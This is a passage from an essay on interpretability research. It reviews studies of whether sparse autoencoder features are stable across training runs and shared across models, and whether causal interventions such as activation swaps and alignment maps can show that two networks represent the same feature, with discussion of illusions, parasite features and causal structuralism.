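Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders disagree because they have seen too little data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. A latent met their strict criterion if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine above 0.7. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met this criterion rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For an older design, it rose from 28% to 47%.

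Reconstruction quality came close to that of the largest autoencoder with far less data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well even when its individual latents have not yet settled. By the looser test of whether encoder and decoder agree on a partner, however distant, the figures were much higher, from 67% to 83% for the common design. But such partners may have little in common. One latent responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

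These figures measure agreement with one large reference run, not between seeds, and the evidence does not justify extrapolating them to 100%. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. The autoencoders' design had a larger effect. With the older design, under 1% of latents were unstable, but the autoencoders explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations instead of 89%.

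This instability may come from the autoencoders rather than the network, since GPT-2 had the same weights, and so the same features, in all 96 runs. When separately trained networks appear to share few features, some of the shortfall is therefore likely to come from the autoencoders. Autoencoders could also make networks appear to share more features than they do, because a latent could recur through a bias common to all autoencoders of one design. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents collapsed on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so stability at least reflects something that the network acquired in training.

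### Removing a latent and its match

Latents with similar directions might still do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Such a network divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each one. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer and matched their latents one to one by direction. The test then has three steps:

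1. Remove a latent's contribution from every patch, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the network's output.
2. Do the same with the latent's match in another autoencoder.
3. Divide the squared distance between the two changes by the squared size of the first.

A pair passes if the result is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first. For example, a match that changes the output in exactly the right way but only half as much scores 0.25 and just passes. Li chose this limit, and a different one would alter the totals. Each setting had 2,560 pairs:

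| Network and layer | Latents in each autoencoder | Average number active at once | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) |

In one control, Li trained only the second autoencoder's encoder and left its directions at their random starting values. In another, Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. No pair passed in either. In a third, Li trained autoencoders on random numbers with the same overall statistics as real activations, and one pair out of 2,560 passed in one of the two settings tested. A pair that passes is therefore very unlikely to have done so by chance, even where only 12% of pairs pass.

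#### Why similar directions are not enough

Li also looked for a cheaper way to predict the outcome, by comparing what the two latents contribute at the layer itself. Let the first latent have direction d and value z_t on patch t, and let its match have direction d′ and value z′_t. Both directions have length 1. Removing the latents subtracts z_t d and z′_t d′ from the patch, so the relative error at the layer is:

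Σ‖z′_t d′ − z_t d‖² / Σz_t²

Now let c be the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between the two lists of values, and r the length of the second list divided by that of the first. Multiplying out the square gives:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose both latents are equally strong overall (r = 1), their directions are nearly identical (c = 0.97), and they are active on much the same patches (ρ = 0.9). The layer error is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.254, just over the limit. Li's rule therefore predicts that removing one latent will not reproduce the effect of removing the other, even though by most standards they would count as the same latent. If ρ rises to 0.95, the error falls to 0.157 and the rule predicts that the effect will be reproduced. A difference in strength can also put the error over the limit. With identical directions and perfectly proportional values, a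 match that is 1.6 times as strong has an error of 0.36.

Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it also worked on new images, where it was wrong for 27 to 42 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on the encoder and decoder directions was wrong for 56 to 81. Pairs that agree at the layer can still disagree at the output. One pair had a layer error of only 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 because later layers amplified the difference, and it kept failing on images that Li had not used to find it.

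Li's results also complicate the idea that recurring subspaces explain away the instability. If the second autoencoder covers the same subspace, several of its latents together might do the work of one latent in the first. Li tested this by fitting the best fixed-weight combination of all the second autoencoder's latents. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs whose directions matched poorly, and the combinations produced a good match for at most 11 of them. A combination can point in the right direction and still be active on the wrong patches. Li studied vision networks and Gerasimov and colleagues studied GPT-2, so the findings do not contradict each other. But two autoencoders that span the same subspace may not offer the same ways to intervene.

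#### Effects in different models

Li compared autoencoders for one network. Comparing effects across separately trained networks is harder because their outputs may not be lists of numbers in a common space, but language models can be compared by the words they produce. Ognev and colleagues amplified a shared latent in each of their four models and listed the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This probably understates the similarity, since a latent for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

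They also amplified 12 latents while the models wrote text. A latent for layers of rock and one for writing in capitals steered all four models towards the expected content or style. Latents that detected single words, such as the names of months, did not steer any of the models this way.

Ognev and colleagues describe the agreement in effects as partial. They gave labelled latents an input score, based on the tokens that activate a latent, and an output score, based on its effect on the tokens the model predicts. Across models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. The labels agreed much more closely. When the researchers labelled 90 latents in each model without looking at the other models' labels, 88 got the same label in all four. Those labels describe the passages that activate a latent most strongly, so latents with the same label can still have different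 effects in different models.

### Do representations converge as models improve?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues defended the bolder claim that networks become more alike as they get better. They reported that larger and better-trained vision and language models represent things more similarly. Their explanation is that pictures and sentences are both products of the same world. A network has to capture some of that world's structure to predict its data well, so networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text should end up with similar representations. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

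Koepke and colleagues re-examined the comparison between different kinds of data at a larger scale in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which Ognev and colleagues cite when they say that the extent of the convergence is contested. Scale matters because, with only a thousand pictures and captions, two networks may agree about which items are most alike just because both separate dogs from bridges. With a million, they would also have to agree about which dogs are most alike.

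The studies of latents do not settle whether there is such a trend. To test it, researchers would have to apply one measure to a series of models that differ mainly in ability. Ognev and colleagues' four original models are all of similar size. Lan and colleagues' models range from 70 million to 9 billion parameters, but the pairs also differ in family, layer and autoencoder. A pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored only 0.3 on SVCCA, well below the 0.70 for the Gemma pair, but the Llama score was for a later layer, and later layers tended to score lower in the other pairs too.

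Convergence would also not show that two networks share features. They can represent exactly the same sentences as similar and still store plurality in different directions or use it differently.

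## Whether matching behaviour under intervention shows sameness

If a feature such as plurality is nothing beyond its causal role, then whatever behaves like plurality under every intervention is plurality. Researchers who use causal abstraction rely on a similar idea when they say a network implements an algorithm because the two respond alike to matching interventions. But in practice, a single network can pass this test for several incompatible algorithms, and even for algorithms it clearly does not use.

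### One small network with thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network so small that they could go through its possible explanations one by one. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build this from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. An explanation of the network should specify which operations the network performs and where.

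The researchers first looked for circuits, which they defined as parts of the network that still get every answer right when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical operation that fitted its activity. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

One neuron can support two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activity above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we count only activity above 1.5 as "true", it computes "and". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete.

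Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its variables. They tested two algorithms by swapping values between inputs, as causal abstraction requires. Both algorithms predicted the result of every swap, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

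The number of circuits is less worrying than it looks, because a circuit that works by itself may not be one the whole network depends on. The swapping test is stricter because it leaves the rest of the network in place, and it still did not distinguish between the two algorithms.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

In that experiment, each variable had its own neurons. An alignment map allows more freedom, because it re-describes the activations before the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function at all. They proved that some map will then match any network to any algorithm for its task, as long as five conditions hold:

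- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gets the task right.

The map works rather like a lookup table. Each input produces a different activation vector, so a flexible enough map can tell all the inputs apart. Every output is reachable, so the map can send each mixture of a base and a source to a vector that produces the answer the algorithm gives. The network has to get the task right because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing, so its ordinary answer must already match the algorithm's. The result resembles Newman's objection to Russell that some relation will fit any pattern if a relation can be an arbitrary list.

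The last condition excludes untrained networks from the proof, but Sutter and colleagues found by experiment that flexible maps can match them too. They first used a version of the puzzle about whether two pairs match. When they allowed only rotations, a trained network matched the expected algorithm much less well in its third layer than in its first, which is a clue about where the network combines the two comparisons. Flexible maps removed this clue because the match was nearly perfect in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most flexible map still gave the predicted answer on over 80% of swaps, on a task with only two possible answers.

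The second task was to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm chooses "Juana" using a single variable that records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest ever learned the task. With a flexible map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the method must have come from the map.

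However, these maps matched poorly on names that had not appeared in training. They also failed to match the trained network to one algorithm for the puzzle, which copies the first item into a variable. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it.

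### Joining halves of two networks

Model stitching compares two networks without describing an algorithm. A researcher takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, and trains a small connecting layer between them. Good performance by the joined network may suggest that the two networks represent the same things at the join, but it does not prove this.

That conclusion would be correct for the two networks that store number and tense in different coordinates, since the connecting layer would only have to rotate one code into the other. But a connecting layer can also join unrelated representations. Suppose one network distinguishes cats from dogs, another distinguishes cars from lorries, and each has an activation that is positive for one kind and negative for the other. If a researcher connects the early layers of the first network to the later layers of the second,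 and trains the connection to produce "car" for cats and "lorry" for dogs, the joined network may do this perfectly, even though the original networks did not represent the same thing.

Stitching is more informative when both networks do the same task and the connecting layer is simple. Even then, good performance shows only that the first network's early layers carry enough information, in a form the connecting layer can convert. The first network might not use that information itself.

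### Makelov and Wu on interpretability illusions

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps along learned directions can produce "interpretability illusions", in which parts of a network that normally do nothing combine to produce the expected effect. Their example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. It has three hidden units:

| Unit | Activity when the input is x | Contribution to the output |
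|---|---|---|
| H1 | x | None |
| H2 | 0 | Twice its activity |
| H3 | x | Its activity |

Without intervention, only H3 contributes to the output. H1 carries the number but has no effect on the output, and H2 could affect it but is always zero. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping only the component along the direction halfway between H1 and H2 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if H1 and H2 together carried the number.

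Makelov and colleagues proposed to detect such cases by removing from the direction whatever later layers ignore. If a swap along the remaining part has much less effect, they count the original direction as an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) showed that H3 fails this test, even though it is the one unit through which the input actually affects the output. The output depends on 2 × H2 + H3, so the part of H3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

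The same calculation gives 2.6 for the false direction, so the genuine one looks worse. Rescaling the shortened direction to length 1 makes both directions give exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the problem worse. Neither version of the test distinguishes H3 from the illusion in this network, which supports their criticism.

Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from real models. Makelov and colleagues had looked in GPT-2 for a direction that records which of two people a sentence names first. In the parts of the model where they reported an illusion, swaps produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap shifted the probabilities. By that measure, a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as an effect of about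 50%, even though the model's answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found a direction that worked on about 70% of swaps in the residual stream, the main list of numbers that GPT-2's layers update in turn.

They reject the word "illusion" because such swaps reveal real facts about how a network responds. They are right about H2, which would change the output if it were active. In Shoemaker's terms, H2 has a conditional power that it never exercises. But H2 is zero for every input, so an explanation of how the network copies a 5 should not mention it. A swap can therefore reveal a real power without showing how the network produces its ordinary behaviour.

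### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that can arise even if every direction is active on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature joins a direction that only detects something to a direction that only steers the output. Each has half the causal role the researcher is looking for, and the swap connects them.

#### How gender can seem to control a verb

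Imagine adding one unit to a language model that handles grammatical number correctly. The new unit records the gender of the subject, with −2 for masculine and +2 for feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. Another unit records number, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and later layers use it to choose the verb. With gender written first, the activations are:

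The man: (−2, −1)

The woman: (+2, −1)

Both subjects take "is". Now swap only the component along the 45-degree direction, (1, 1)/√2, from "the woman" into "the man":

1. The component for "the man" is (−2 − 1)/√2 = −3/√2.
2. The component for "the woman" is (2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2.
3. The difference is 4/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2).
4. The result is (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, +1).

The number unit now has its plural value, so the model continues "The man" with "are". Gender seems to have changed the verb, although the gender unit has no effect when the model runs normally.

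This shows that a swap can leak information from one unit into another. It does not show that the model fully fits the false algorithm, where masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Without a swap, the model still uses "is" with "the woman", but the false algorithm requires "are".

The swap works because the gender values are large. If they were −1 and +1, as in the paper's own version of the example, it would add only (1, 1) and leave the number unit at 0, halfway between singular and plural. But a linear map that is not a rotation can make the swap work even with these values. One such map sends each pair (g, n), where g is gender and n is number, to (g, n − g). "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Replacing the first entry for "the man" with the first entry for "the woman" gives (1, 0). When this is converted back, g = 1 and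 n − g = 0, so n = 1, which means plural. The experimenter changed only the gender entry, but number changed too because the swap held n − g fixed.

Sutter and colleagues prove that maps of this kind can produce such effects whenever a few conditions hold. One direction must cleanly separate the two kinds of input, and a second direction, not parallel to the first, must steer the output. Inputs of the same kind must also be close enough together that swapping them does not change the output by accident. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions, including a wide enough gap between the two kinds of input.

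#### Agreement and addition in real models

To test whether this happens in real models, the researchers trained maps to make a subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, these maps changed the verb much more reliably than rotations alone, even on sentences not used in training.

The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5b. Sutter and colleagues measured the effect on a logarithmic scale, and the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. A score of 2.83 means the swap multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, scoring 2.53 against 2.46. The effect therefore occurs in more than one model, and simple maps such as rotations can also produce it.

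It is implausible that gender controls the number of an English verb. The second experiment concerns a more plausible feature, the "carry" in addition. To add 27 and 64, people usually add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. There is nothing to carry in 18 + 11. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

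Llama-3.1-8b gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but earlier researchers could not find its carry variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums, and in layer 20 it seemed to find one. Further tests suggested that it was a parasite:

- Removing the two-dimensional space that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average.
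- The researchers could train the map to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, depending on whether there was a carry. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount.

The second result is particularly telling because a real carry in two-digit addition changes the answer by 10, and there is no reason for it to control a change of 7. The model evidently has directions that separate sums with a carry from sums without one, and directions that raise or lower the answer, and the map can connect the two arbitrarily. The model may still have a genuine carry variable in some other form. The small loss of accuracy is not conclusive by itself, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

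### How to make the test stricter

The most obvious remedy is to restrict the maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia-410m at different stages of training, a flexible map matched the algorithm at every stage, even before training. A linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end, and its score rose roughly as the model's performance did. This suggests the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. But its score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task. Allowing only linear maps would also miss anything a network stores non-linearly.

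Requiring the map to work on new inputs guards against lookup tables, and would rule out the flexible maps that failed on unfamiliar names. Wu and colleagues raise the same issue about an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction that only has to turn one known answer into another is likely to work only for those facts.

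Parasites can still meet this requirement. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and trained a map so that the topic of a sentence would control whether Llama judged it positive or negative, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swaps multiplied the probability of the intended judgement relative to the other by about 37. The parasite generalised because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that changes its judgement.

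It helps to check how inputs lead to outputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space found by the map and recorded the output at each. For genuine number agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasites, the two kinds of input differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other, so activations reached the regions that produced the changed outputs only through the swap, never from ordinary inputs.

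Removing a component also helps, as in Li's comparison of matched latents. In the copying network, setting H1 or H2 to zero changes nothing, while setting H3 to zero makes the output zero. In the gender example, removing the gender unit leaves every verb unchanged. A swap shows that a component can change the output, whereas removal tests whether the network was using it. Removal can still miss a component that was in use, because a backup may take over.

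Having several explanations may not always be a problem. Physicists can describe a planet's motion in terms of forces or energy and get the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation of a network only has to help people predict and control it, so several could be acceptable at once. This view works well for the neuron that computes both "or" and "and", since each description leaves out a different detail. They also note that choosing the simplest explanation would not have singled out one explanation in their experiments.

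Several descriptions of the same network can all be correct only if their predictions don't conflict, including predictions about ordinary inputs and about interventions that nobody used to find the match. Parasitic descriptions are less likely to meet this condition. For example, if gender controlled the verb, changing "the man" to "the woman" in the text would change "is" to "are". It doesn't, so that explanation is false.

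### Effects that change with the context

Even a latent that the model uses may have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. They used three kinds of sparse autoencoder, all trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

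They distinguish two sorts of latent by an analogy with programming. A value-like latent is associated with fixed information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like latent is associated with an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Removing this copying latent should make "apple" less likely when that word is "apple", and "car" less likely when it is "car".

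The pointer-like latents clearly affected the model's answers. In one task, the model had to learn from examples in the prompt which label goes with which words. On questions it had previously got right, removing nine of these latents reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet very few of the pointer-like latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. The researchers made 239 selections of such latents across the tasks and autoencoders. In 159 cases, the effects did not fit any of the patterns they had defined. In 74 of the remaining 80, the effects were spread over many directions or showed no clear structure, and they followed a single direction in only three.

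Value-like latents were slightly more orderly. Of those with enough data, 14% to 36% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, depending on the autoencoder. Only 25 out of 10,632 had effects in a single direction. These figures come from one layer of one model, so other models may behave differently, and the researchers used at most 64 contexts for each latent.

A copying latent helps the model copy whatever word is in a certain place. Someone who tested it only on prompts about apples might conclude that its role is to promote the word "apple", and on prompts about cars it would seem to be a different feature. Two latents in different networks could likewise have the same effects on one set of prompts and different effects on another, so a comparison needs to vary the context as well as the intervention.

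Someone who individuates properties by their roles can accept that a property's effects depend on context. In Shoemaker's example, being knife-shaped is the same property in steel and in butter, although only the steel knife can cut wood. Similarly, the copying latent has a stable conditional role, even though its effects vary with context.

### Whether the role or the measurement is at fault

Most of these failures come from measuring too little of the causal role. The parasite has the right inputs and, after a swap, the right outputs, but in the unaltered model the detected gender does not produce the verb. That missing connection is itself a causal fact, and if we include it in the profile, we can tell the parasite from a genuine feature without appealing to a hidden nature.

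The successful swaps in untrained language models also depend on a map that researchers trained to produce the right answers. The model and map together may have the algorithm's causal role, but the model alone does not. Similarly, a compass needle that points north only because someone keeps moving a hidden magnet does not itself detect north.

The small network that computes "exclusive or" is a harder case. The researchers know every weight in it, so they can work out what each neuron would do under any intervention. This knowledge still doesn't settle which of the two algorithms the network implements, or where.

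Learning a neuron's inner nature would not show whether to count its activity as true above 0.5 or above 1.5, so it would not help a quidditist who takes this as evidence that roles are not enough. The neuron's complete role is definite and includes more than either "or" or "and". Which part of that role to call the algorithm depends on the level of description, as does whether two corkscrews work in the same way.

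The example therefore does not count against causal structuralism, which concerns the complete profiles of natural properties, but it does count against a looser idea common in interpretability, that a feature is whatever passes a chosen set of swaps. If that idea were right, one network would implement both algorithms at once, gender would control English verbs once someone trained the right map, and a latent could become a different feature when the prompts changed from apples to cars.
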